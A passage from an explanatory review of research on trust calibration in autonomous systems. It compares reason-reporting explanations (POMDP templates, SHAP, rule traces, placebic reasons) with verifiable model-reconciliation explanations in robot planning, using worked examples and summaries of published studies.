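# Do Explanations That People Can Verify Improve Trust in Autonomous Systems?

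## Trust, reliance and what it means to calibrate them

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Many still have a human supervisor, who can stop or overrule them and must decide how far to trust them. Engineers have built robots, planning software and AI advisers that can explain their decisions, often hoping to raise people's trust. More trust helps only where the system deserves it, so the harder question is whether explanations make trust more accurate, and which kind does that best.

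An explanation is information about why a system chose as it did. It is verifiable when it lets a person determine whether the decision is correct with less effort than solving the task alone. For example, a robot is searching a damaged building for survivors. Its plan, the sequence of actions it is about to carry out, leads through a long service corridor, although the supervisor's map shows a hallway running straight to the target room. The supervisor can let the robot go or order it back. The robot could report that its route planner rated the corridor the best route. This is a reason-reporting explanation, which describes how or why the system reached its decision, whether or not the listener can check it. Or the robot could send a camera image of rubble blocking the hallway, which the map doesn't show. The image corrects what the supervisor expected, a method planning researchers call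 model reconciliation, and lets the supervisor judge the detour without searching the building.

Either message might get the supervisor to agree. But the robot's route may be a mistake, and then agreement is the wrong result.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on cockpits, ships and factories. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help with the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a recommendation or letting a robot proceed. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance. An operator who trusts a machine may have no time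 to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The operator's workload and self-confidence also affect whether they rely on the machine.

Trust belongs to the person, so the corresponding property of the machine needs its own term. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "trustworthiness" for the extent to which a robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance. People's trust in a robot can increase without the robot becoming more trustworthy, and vice versa.

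The usual terms for the ways reliance goes wrong come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor a machine poorly or biases their decisions towards its output. Disuse is the neglect of a machine that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

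Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a gas alarm on the rescue robot sounds in 99% of rooms with a leak and in 5% of rooms without one. If one room in a hundred has a leak, the alarm will sound correctly in 99 of 10,000 rooms and falsely in 495. A supervisor who learns from experience to ignore the alarm is being sensible, but will still miss the leaks.

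### Calibration overall and case by case

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, express this by comparing $P_{auto}$, the chance that the system succeeds at a task, with $P_{trust}$, the person's estimate of that chance. Overtrust means $P_{trust} > P_{auto}$, and undertrust means the reverse. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and undertrust (which Lee and See call distrust) tends to produce disuse. Lee and See therefore advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

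Trust that matches a system's average reliability can still be wrong in particular conditions, though. Suppose the rescue robot picks a good route 95% of the time in clear air and 20% of the time in smoke, and four in five routes run through clear air. Its overall reliability is then 80%. A supervisor who expects 80% everywhere has perfectly calibrated trust on average, but trusts the robot somewhat too little in clear air and far too much in smoke.

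Lee and See name two things this supervisor lacks, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to one function of the machine, or to its state at one moment, rather than to the machine as a whole. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) applies these ideas to robots that explain themselves. Its example is a vehicle trained on plenty of highway data but little from city streets. The driver needs to calibrate trust locally, street by street, but also needs a global measure, such as miles between failures, as a starting point for roads new to both driver and vehicle.

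Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, treat trust calibration as a decision the supervisor makes in each case, to accept the machine's output or override it. They point out that a test accuracy of 99% does not help the supervisor recognise the one case in a hundred where the machine is wrong, or judge whether the present case resembles the ones in the test.

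An explanation could improve accuracy in two separate ways. It could bring a person's average trust into line with the system's average reliability (overall calibration), and it could help the person accept the system's right decisions and reject its wrong ones (discrimination).

### A hundred recommendations

In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a supervisor accepts or rejects each one. The supervisor's decision is correct if they accept a right recommendation or reject a wrong one. Without an explanation, the supervisor accepts 70% of both the right and the wrong recommendations. A persuasive explanation raises both rates to 90%. With a checkable explanation, the supervisor accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones.

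| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| All recommendations accepted (of 100) | 70 | 90 | 78 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 62 | 74 | 86 |
| Share of accepted recommendations that were right | 80% | 80% | 92% |

The persuasive and checkable explanations both raise acceptance and the number of correct decisions, which makes the persuasive one look better than it is. It adds 12 correct decisions only because the robot is usually right. The supervisor who reads it accepts 90 recommendations and rejects 10, and 80% of each group are right, so the supervisor does no better than chance at picking out the right ones. Accepting every recommendation unread would produce 80 correct decisions, compared with the supervisor's 74. With the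 checkable explanation, only 8 of the 22 rejected recommendations are right, so that supervisor is telling good routes from bad.

The general formula is short. If the system is right with probability $r$, and the person accepts right recommendations at rate $h$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, the share of correct decisions is

$$C = rh + (1-r)(1-f).$$

When the person cannot discriminate, $h$ and $f$ are the same number, and raising it changes $C$ at the rate $2r-1$. Persuasion therefore pays whenever the system is right more than half the time, and costs whenever it is not. Had the robot been right in only 40 cases of 100, the persuasive explanation would have cut correct decisions from 46 to 42, while the checkable one would have raised them to 78. (All this assumes a yes-or-no task. A supervisor who rejects a bad route still has to find a good one.)

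Relying on the robot as often as it is right is also not enough if a person cannot tell its correct recommendations from its mistakes. A supervisor who accepted 80 of the 100 recommendations at random would match the robot's 80% accuracy but would still accept, on average, 16 of its 20 mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose results closely resemble the persuasive column. In it, 240 people each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. One group saw only the model's verdict. The other three also saw either a written explanation, two separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or all of these. People who saw everything accepted right advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who saw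 only the verdict, but they rejected wrong advice 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%. Their accuracy was higher, at 66.9% compared with 61.8%, but still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the advice. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong advice, so the safe reading is that people got no better at catching errors. Adding only the written explanation raised acceptance of right advice by about five percentage points, with no detectable change in the rejection of wrong advice.

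People in that experiment were less likely to reject wrong advice when they could see that the model's photograph-based and specification-based verdicts agreed, even though agreement was no evidence that the model was right. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often whether the two verdicts agreed or not. On the cars where they agreed, people who could see the agreement rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who could not.

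Counting errors can also mislead about the remedy. In the persuasive column, the supervisor wrongly accepts 18 recommendations and wrongly rejects 8, which suggests too much reliance, yet accepting more would raise the score from 74 to 80, which suggests too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out the same contradiction in published studies and resolve it by separating two losses. They measure reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, because agreement does not show whether the person followed the AI. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of all the available information. Reliance loss is what this decision-maker would lose by having to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. Discrimination loss is the remainder, which arises because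 the person followed the AI in the wrong cases. This distinction matters for design because a person with a false idea of the AI's accuracy may only need to see the accuracy figure, whereas a person who knows the figure and still picks the wrong cases needs better information about each case, or more reason to attend to it.

### Grading a choice by its outcome or by its strategy

The table grades each acceptance by whether the recommendation turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and describes it as a poor standard. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting a recommendation is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, and rejecting it is appropriate otherwise.

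Outcome grading and strategy grading can lead to opposite judgments of the same choice. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person has been right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, but this is the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong. Accepting the answer was inappropriate under outcome grading but appropriate under strategy grading, and nearly anyone would agree with the second judgment. Fok and Weld also imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same AI prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under outcome grading the lender was right to follow the AI once and wrong to follow it the other time, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Outcome grading can also count a poor decision as appropriate because it happened to turn out well, as when a supervisor approves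 a route through smoke, knowing that the rescue robot usually fails there, and the robot gets through.

Under strategy grading, whether reliance is appropriate depends on the information behind the person's expectation. Suppose the supervisor in the worked example knows only that the robot is right 80% of the time and that his or her own guesses are worse. The supervisor should then accept all 100 recommendations, and all 20 wrong acceptances count as appropriate. But always accepting the recommendations can't make the pair more accurate than the robot alone. To do better, the supervisor needs information that varies from case to case. Fok and Weld mention photographers who override automatic exposure when they see snow. An explanation can also provide such information, but on their theory it helps only if the person can use it to verify the answer.

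Good reliance also doesn't guarantee good results. In an example from Fok and Weld, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time and whose explanations always let them tell when it is right. Each accepts the AI's right answers and sorts the other images alone. Their outcome-graded reliance is nearly flawless, but working with the AI raises Avery's accuracy only from 80% to 82%, and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should look first at the team's performance, and above all at complementary performance, where human and AI together do better than either does alone.

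Their objection to outcome grading is decisive for a single choice but much weaker for an experiment. Luck evens out over hundreds of trials, so if people accept right advice much more often than wrong advice, they are using real information to tell the two apart. Strategy grading also has a practical weakness, since someone has to know how accurate the person and the machine are on each kind of case, and people may estimate their own accuracy poorly.

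### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking participants to mark on a rating scale whether they trust the system's output or would follow its advice. Reliance can be observed, and a common measure is compliance, the number of a participant's decisions that match the robot's. Sanneman and Shah recommend using a trust scale and a behavioural measure together.

Following a system's advice does not always mean relying on it, because a person might have chosen the same route anyway. Many experiments therefore have participants decide alone, then show them the advice, then ask for a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used a stepwise procedure like this. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, which limits what the experiments show about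 professional supervisors. On the evidence reviewed, trust ratings do not indicate whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and someone who distrusts a system may still have to use it.

People's behaviour can even be the opposite of what their ratings suggest. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. The questionnaire measured a general disposition, whereas the monitoring task required attention to one machine at one moment.

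Behavioural measures also need careful interpretation. Perkins and colleagues ran an online game in which each player searched a simulated building alongside a robot. After each of ten rounds, before seeing the robot's score, the player decided whether to add its findings to the team's. Perkins and colleagues call this decision a measure of trust, though strictly it measures reliance. In one version the robot lost points in every round. After players read an apology and a promise of improvement, the number who accepted its findings rose from 10 to 18. In another version the robot gained points in every round, and a warning that it would do badly next time cut the number from 23 to 13. The groups were small, and players began to disregard the messages after about two rounds. Perkins and colleagues count both shifts as evidence that the messages work, since each went in the intended direction.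 But both made reliance worse, because more players accepted findings that lost points and fewer accepted findings that gained them.

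## Explanations that report the system's reasons

An explanation that reports the system's reasons might include the rule the system applied, the inputs that counted most, or the system's confidence. Such an explanation may be false. People can verify some of these explanations, such as when a robot reports a sensor reading that the supervisor can also check.

A single decision can show the main forms of explanation. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a person and a simulated scout robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building and declares it safe or dangerous, and the person then enters with or without protective gear. If the person meets danger without gear, they die and the team has to search the whole town again. It takes about a minute to put the gear on and take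 it off. Suppose the robot scans a doctor's office and declares it safe.

The oldest form is the rule trace, which lists the facts and rules that led to a conclusion. It comes from expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists. Here, a trace might show that the district is quiet, that the camera detected no gunmen, and that rule 7 classes any building that meets both conditions as safe. The person can follow each step, but the trace doesn't show whether rule 7 is a good rule.

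A model that learned from past data may have no rules to list. A feature weighting instead divides the model's output among its inputs. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, describe a widely used method called SHAP, which takes its formula from cooperative game theory. Suppose the model receives its $n$ inputs one at a time, in some order $\pi$, and let $B_\pi$ be the inputs that arrive before input $i$. If $v(B)$ is the model's output given only the inputs in $B$, the share of input $i$ is

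$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\bigr].$$

The share of input $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. Suppose the model rates an average building 70% likely to be safe. The rating rises to 90% given only that the district is quiet, to 89% given only that the camera reading is clear, and to 97% given both. The district adds 20 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is 14. The camera reading adds 19 or 7, so its share is 13. The explanation is then 70 + 14 + 13 = 97.

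Other systems report reasons in the terms people use for their own actions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) covers software agents that designers program with beliefs, desires and intentions. It explains their actions using desires, beliefs and "valuings", which are preferences between options. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why?" has six parts: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann (whose office also has coffee) was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A similar explanation for the scout robot might be that it wanted a quick search, believed the office was safe, and valued saving a minute above protecting the gear.

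### Sentences from a robot's decision model

The robot in the Wang experiments chooses its actions by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of a problem in which an agent has to act without seeing everything that matters. The robot can't see whether a gunman is hiding in the office. It has only sensor readings, which may be wrong, so it assigns a probability to each possibility and updates them after each reading. It then works out what each action would probably lead to and picks the one with the best expected result. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and the action taken.

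The model has six parts. The states $S$ are the possible facts about the world, including hidden ones. The actions $A$ are the robot's options. The transition probabilities $P$ give the chance that an action leads to each outcome. The observations $\Omega$ are the possible sensor readings, and the observation function $O$ gives the chance of each reading in each state. The reward $R$ assigns each state a number, based here on the buildings searched, the teammate's health and the time used.

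In a simplified case, 10 of every 100 buildings in quiet districts contain a gunman. The camera misses a gunman 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. It therefore gives a clear reading for 93 buildings, the 90 empty ones and 3 where it missed a gunman. After a clear reading, the robot calculates a 90/93, or about 97%, probability that the office is safe. If starting again takes ten minutes, entering without gear loses an average of about 19 seconds (3 chances in 93 of losing 600 seconds). Wearing the gear takes 60 seconds, so the robot declares the office safe.

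Wang and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each part of the model, and the robot's software fills in the templates as it runs. For this decision, the templates would produce roughly the following.

| Part of the model | What the software uses | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ($A$) | The action with the highest expected reward | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Belief ($S$) | The probability that the office is safe | "I am 97% confident about this assessment." |
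| Outcome likelihood ($P$) | The chance of injury, weighted by belief | "You have a 3% chance of injury without protective gear." |
| Observation ($\Omega$) | The latest sensor reading | "My camera has detected no armed gunmen." |
| Sensor accuracy ($O$) | The chance that the camera misses a gunman | "My camera will miss armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Reward ($R$) | The expected reward, computed separately for each goal | "You will probably be safe without the gear, and leaving it off will save time." |

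The injury figure, for example, is $\sum_s b(s)\Pr(\text{injury} \mid s, \text{no gear})$, where $b(s)$ is the probability the robot assigns to state $s$. If a gunman always injures an unprotected visitor, this equals the 3% chance that a gunman is there. The reward sentence can reveal the robot's priorities. If its designers had given the teammate's health little weight, the robot would declare buildings safe on much weaker evidence, and its sensor reports would not show this.

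Suppose the office is one of the three where the camera missed a gunman. The robot would produce the same six sentences, and all six would describe its reasoning accurately. The person would know that about 3% of such declarations are wrong, but could not tell that this is one of them.

The figures are also accurate only if the model is. If dirt covers the lens and the camera misses every gunman, 10% of its "clear" readings will be wrong, but the robot will still report 97% confidence.

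### The argument from understanding to trust

The case for such reports rests on two premises, which Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2015) set out in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations*. The first, for which they cite work by Lee and Moray (1992), is that people trust a system more accurately when they understand more accurately how it decides. The second, for which they cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), is that explaining the decision process gives people this understanding. If both hold, explanations should make trust more accurate.

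The first premise holds only for some kinds of understanding. A supervisor who knows that the robot depends on its camera, and that the camera fails in smoke, can trust the robot less in smoke. Knowing only that the robot maximises expected reward, even if true, does not help a supervisor decide when to overrule it. A track record can also give people accurate trust on average, without any understanding of the system.

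Sanneman and Shah, following Lee and See, distinguish between explanations of a robot's purpose, process and performance. In their example, a factory robot could state that it lifts parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense a person in its workspace (purpose), that it chooses objects from pre-programmed schedules (process), or that it places items correctly 90% of the time (performance). The purpose and performance statements bear directly on when to rely on the robot, but the process statement helps only if the listener can work out from it where the robot will fail.

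Experiments have mostly tested whether explanations raise trust or reliance, which is a weaker claim than the first premise. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. The correlation does not show whether that trust was accurate. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment on counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed the output. Explanations that gave a range of values raised reliance compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The explanations with ranges no longer raised reliance when participants could not see key features of the case.

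The second premise has better evidence, some of it favourable. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best ages at which to claim Social Security, the US state pension, in ten practice scenarios. Everyone saw the right answer after each scenario. One group of 63 received no explanation, another read an explanation that added no information, and a third read an informative one. All three groups then completed ten new scenarios without help, for bonus pay. The informative group made smaller errors than the group given uninformative explanations (p = 0.0025). Its errors were also smaller than those of the group given no explanation, but not significantly so (p = 0.073). It earned significantly higher bonuses than either group.

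The informative explanations taught participants how pensions work. But nobody could learn when the system would be wrong, because its answers during practice were always the best ones. Participants rated the empty and informative explanations as equally satisfying, so a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the difference in what people learned.

People can also think they have understood an explanation when they haven't. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. Feature weightings also have a mixed record. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which SHAP and a similar method led to less accurate decisions than the raw data alone. Winikoff found no clear benefit from having the agent explain itself, and in some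 situations a full explanation did worse than none.

### Debugging, audit and learning weak points

Reason reports are more useful to people who have time, other evidence, or many cases to learn from. An engineer who reads that the camera misses 30% of gunmen can check that figure against a bench test. If the test gives 60%, the engineer has found a fault in the model. A rule trace similarly shows the engineer which rule to correct.

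After an accident, an investigator wants to know which reading, belief or priority led the robot to call the building safe. Winikoff lists accountability and traceability among the reasons for making autonomous systems explain themselves. An explanation for this purpose has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the system reached its decision, but it does not have to let anyone check the decision before acting on it.

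A supervisor who uses a system repeatedly can learn its weak points by comparing its reports with what happened. Wang, Pynadath and Hill built an experiment around this possibility in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. One version of their robot has a faulty camera that sometimes misses gunmen, while its chemical sensor and microphone work properly. Each participant completes three missions of eight buildings and finds out on entering each building whether the robot was right. In one condition, the robot reports what each sensor found. A participant who twice meets gunmen after hearing that the camera saw none can begin to suspect the camera. Someone who hears only that the building is safe can learn that the robot sometimes errs, but not which sensor is faulty.

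Confidence reports could help even if a participant doesn't know which sensor is broken. The faulty camera sometimes conflicts with the other sensors, which lowers the robot's confidence, so the participant might learn to treat low confidence as a warning. (The results come later, with the other experiments on robots that err.) With either kind of explanation, people can learn which reports to doubt only if they survive the first few mistakes and find out what happened in the building.

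### Reasons that raise trust without informing

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which Wang and colleagues cite for their second premise, also contains evidence against their conclusion. It reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Participants looked at slides of the terrain at nearby Fort Sill and indicated whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had read an explanation of why the aid might err. Reading the explanation increased their trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted."

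This effect is surprising because the explanation amounts to a warning. People probably see an error with a known cause as an exception, whereas an unexplained error makes them doubt the whole machine. The explanation prevented disuse of a reliable aid but encouraged misuse of an unreliable one. A general account of why an aid might err can lead people to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, as the persuasive explanation did in the worked example of a hundred recommendations.

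The explanation in the Dzindolet studies had some content, but other researchers have asked whether content matters, and most of them start from an experiment at a photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had a stranger approach 120 people at a copying machine and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the stranger had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the stranger had more.

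| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small favour but made no difference for the big one. Langer and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to pay attention to a reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

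These numbers are much less certain than the experiment's fame suggests. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (Gelman, 2024) pools the two kinds of favour and finds agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. The empty reason adds 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so the true effect could easily be zero. For the small favour alone, the gain is 33 points with a standard error of 14. That is statistically significant by the usual test, but it is one of several comparisons that Langer and colleagues could have picked out.

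Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the set-up in further studies and did not replicate the result. In a study of 82 people, fewer agreed when the stranger said "because I don't want to wait" than when the stranger claimed to feel really sick, so people were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not." This fairly describes their original table, but it is a weaker claim than the popular version that any reason will do.

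Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to plan a diet for an imaginary mother using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw explanations with some content, such as that the algorithm used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs, along with the system's certainty about each recommendation.

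On a five-point scale, the median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 with no explanation, 4 with empty explanations and 5 with real ones. The three groups gave median responses of 1, 4 and 5 when asked whether the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable. The empty explanations conveyed nothing about the algorithm, but they produced half of the increase in trust and most of the increase in perceived understanding.

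Explanations may also have affected what people chose. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four of the ten people in each of the other groups. This is only suggestive, because even if explanations had no effect, all four salads in a comparison of two groups would land in the same group about 9% of the time. Empty explanations may therefore raise trust and reliance, but the experiment can't show whether they made either less accurate, because neither lunch choice was clearly right. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a group with empty explanations, so that researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of simply receiving one.

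Later results are mixed, and Shymanski and colleagues list several in their review. Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, but Liu found that they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. Nourani and colleagues found that people's confidence depended on whether an image classifier's heatmaps were meaningful or meaningless. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition, and fewer followed the AI when they saw one of these explanations than when they saw none.

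Differences in stakes may explain some of this disagreement. Eiband and colleagues deliberately modelled their task on the small favour and left medical and other high-risk decisions for later work. Langer's account implies that a supervisor deciding whether to send someone into a building should attend to what the robot reports. But attention helps only if the report contains something that distinguishes right decisions from wrong ones, and the scout robot's six sentences were the same in both cases.

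Expertise also seems to affect how people respond to explanations. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with AI systems of different quality. Average trust on a five-point scale rose from 2.98 with no explanation to 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Having an explanation influenced novices most, while experts adjusted their trust to the system's quality.

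The people who most need to check an AI's reasons may be the least inclined to. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could base their decisions on the AI's explanation or on the underlying evidence. Those who reported more willingness to rely on the AI used its explanations somewhat more often (r = 0.26), while those who used the evidence reported less willingness. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." The correlation is small and doesn't establish which came first, but the comment suggests that distrust led to checking.

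## Explanations that start from what the human expects

A reason report can be accurate and still leave the listener puzzled, because it doesn't account for what the listener believes. Suppose the rescue robot reports that corridor B is the best route, which is true on the robot's map. But the supervisor's map shows corridor B blocked and a shorter corridor open, so the report doesn't clear up the supervisor's confusion.

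Earlier planning systems justified a plan in terms of their own model of the task, and their designers assumed that this would help people too. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of explanation a "soliloquy". It may help an expert who is debugging the planner and knows its workings well, but most people understand the task differently from the system. For them, the paper proposes model reconciliation, in which the robot works out which of the human's beliefs make its plan look wrong and corrects those.

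The approach borrows from research on how people explain things to each other. In a follow-up study with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) list three properties of such explanations. They are contrastive, because they answer "why this rather than that?", where "that" is an alternative the listener had in mind (the foil). They are selective, because the explainer picks a few causes out of many, and social, because the explainer adapts them to the listener's beliefs. Model reconciliation is contrastive because the robot's plan has to end up at least as good as every alternative the human could think of, selective because the robot looks for the fewest corrections that achieve this, and social because it starts from the human's beliefs.

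### The robot's model and the human's model of the robot

A planning model consists of the starting facts, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before the robot can take it), effects and a cost. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of a plan $\pi$ in a model $M$. It equals the sum of the costs of the plan's actions, or infinity if the plan would fail in that model. $C^*_M$ is the lowest cost of any plan in $M$.

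The method uses two of these models, the robot's own ($M^R$) and the human's beliefs about the robot's situation, abilities and goals ($M^R_h$). Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*) point out that a robot can't learn $M^R_h$ just by watching what people do. For example, a supervisor who steps over rubble easily may still believe that a wheeled robot can't cross it.

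The robot chooses a plan that is cheapest in its own model, so $C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}$. The plan puzzles the human if it is not also cheapest in the human's model. An explanation $E$ is a set of changes to the human's model, which turn it into an updated model $\widehat{M}$. The explanation is complete if

$$C(\pi, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}.$$

In other words, once the human accepts the changes, no other plan looks better than the robot's.

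Every change has to agree with the robot's model. This rules out deliberate lies but not mistakes, such as reporting rubble that is on the robot's map only because of a faulty sensor.

Suppose a supervisor's map shows three corridors to the target room: A is open at a cost of 4, B is blocked, and C is open at a cost of 10. The robot has found that A is blocked and B is open at a cost of 6. It has also found that door D, which the supervisor believes is open, is blocked, but no route requires D. The robot plans to use B, but the supervisor expects it to use A.

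| Facts the robot sends | Cost of B on the supervisor's updated map | Cheapest route on that map |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | A (4) |
| D is blocked | Impossible | A (4) |
| A is blocked | Impossible | C (10) |
| B is open | 6 | A (4) |
| A is blocked, B is open | 6 | B (6) |
| A is blocked, B is open, D is blocked | 6 | B (6) |

The robot has to tell the supervisor both that A is blocked and that B is open. If it says only that B is open, the supervisor learns that the plan can work but still believes A is open. The plan is then executable on the supervisor's updated map but not optimal, because B costs 6 and A costs 4. If the robot says only that A is blocked, the supervisor will expect it to take C.

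An explanation can be partial. In the 2017 paper, an update qualifies as an explanation if it narrows the gap between the cost of the robot's plan and the cost of the best plan, both measured in the human's model. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) describes reconciliation in the same terms. The update "B is open" narrows the gap from infinity to 2, and adding "A is blocked" closes it.

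### How much to tell the human

The simplest complete explanation is a model patch, which gives the human every difference between the two models. In the corridor example, it contains all three facts, including the irrelevant one about door D. A model patch is easy to compute, but a real building might differ from its floor plan in dozens of ways, and a supervisor in the middle of a rescue doesn't have time to read about them all.

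A plan patch gives only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. If travelling along each corridor counts as a separate action, the plan patch here is "B is open". A plan patch makes the plan executable in the human's model but does not guarantee that it looks best, and it may also include facts that the human doesn't need. (For their experiments with people, Chakraborti and colleagues modified the plan patch to take into account one of the plans that the human thinks best. In this example, that would add "A is blocked".)

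A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes to the human's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model. In this example, the explanation is "A is blocked, B is open".

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the human learns something else that is true. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this expects the robot to move a block by picking it up, driving across and putting it down, and wonders why the plan includes tucking the arm. The robot only has to explain that driving requires a tucked arm.

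Suppose the person later reads that driving also requires a lowered torso. They don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, so they think the robot needs a separate step for the torso and that its plan will fail. This would not have happened if the explanation had instead been that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. After that explanation, nothing else the person could learn from the robot's model would make the plan look worse.

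A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one that stays complete whatever remaining differences the human discovers. It is never shorter than the minimally complete explanation, but it may not contain the same facts. In the Fetch example, the two have no facts in common. In the corridor example, they are the same, since the only fact left out is that door D is blocked, and the explanation stays complete if the human learns this.

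The choice between them could affect trust over a long mission. A person whose explanation turns out to be wrong may conclude that the robot misled them, even though everything it reported was true.

Several explanations may also have the same minimal size. If rubble blocks corridor A in two places, reporting either pile is enough to rule the corridor out. The two reports are equally good under the formal definition, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value theoretically equivalent updates differently.

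### Searching through possible models

An ordinary planner searches for a sequence of actions within one model. The software instead finds an explanation by searching through the models between the human's and the robot's. It finds a minimally complete explanation as follows.

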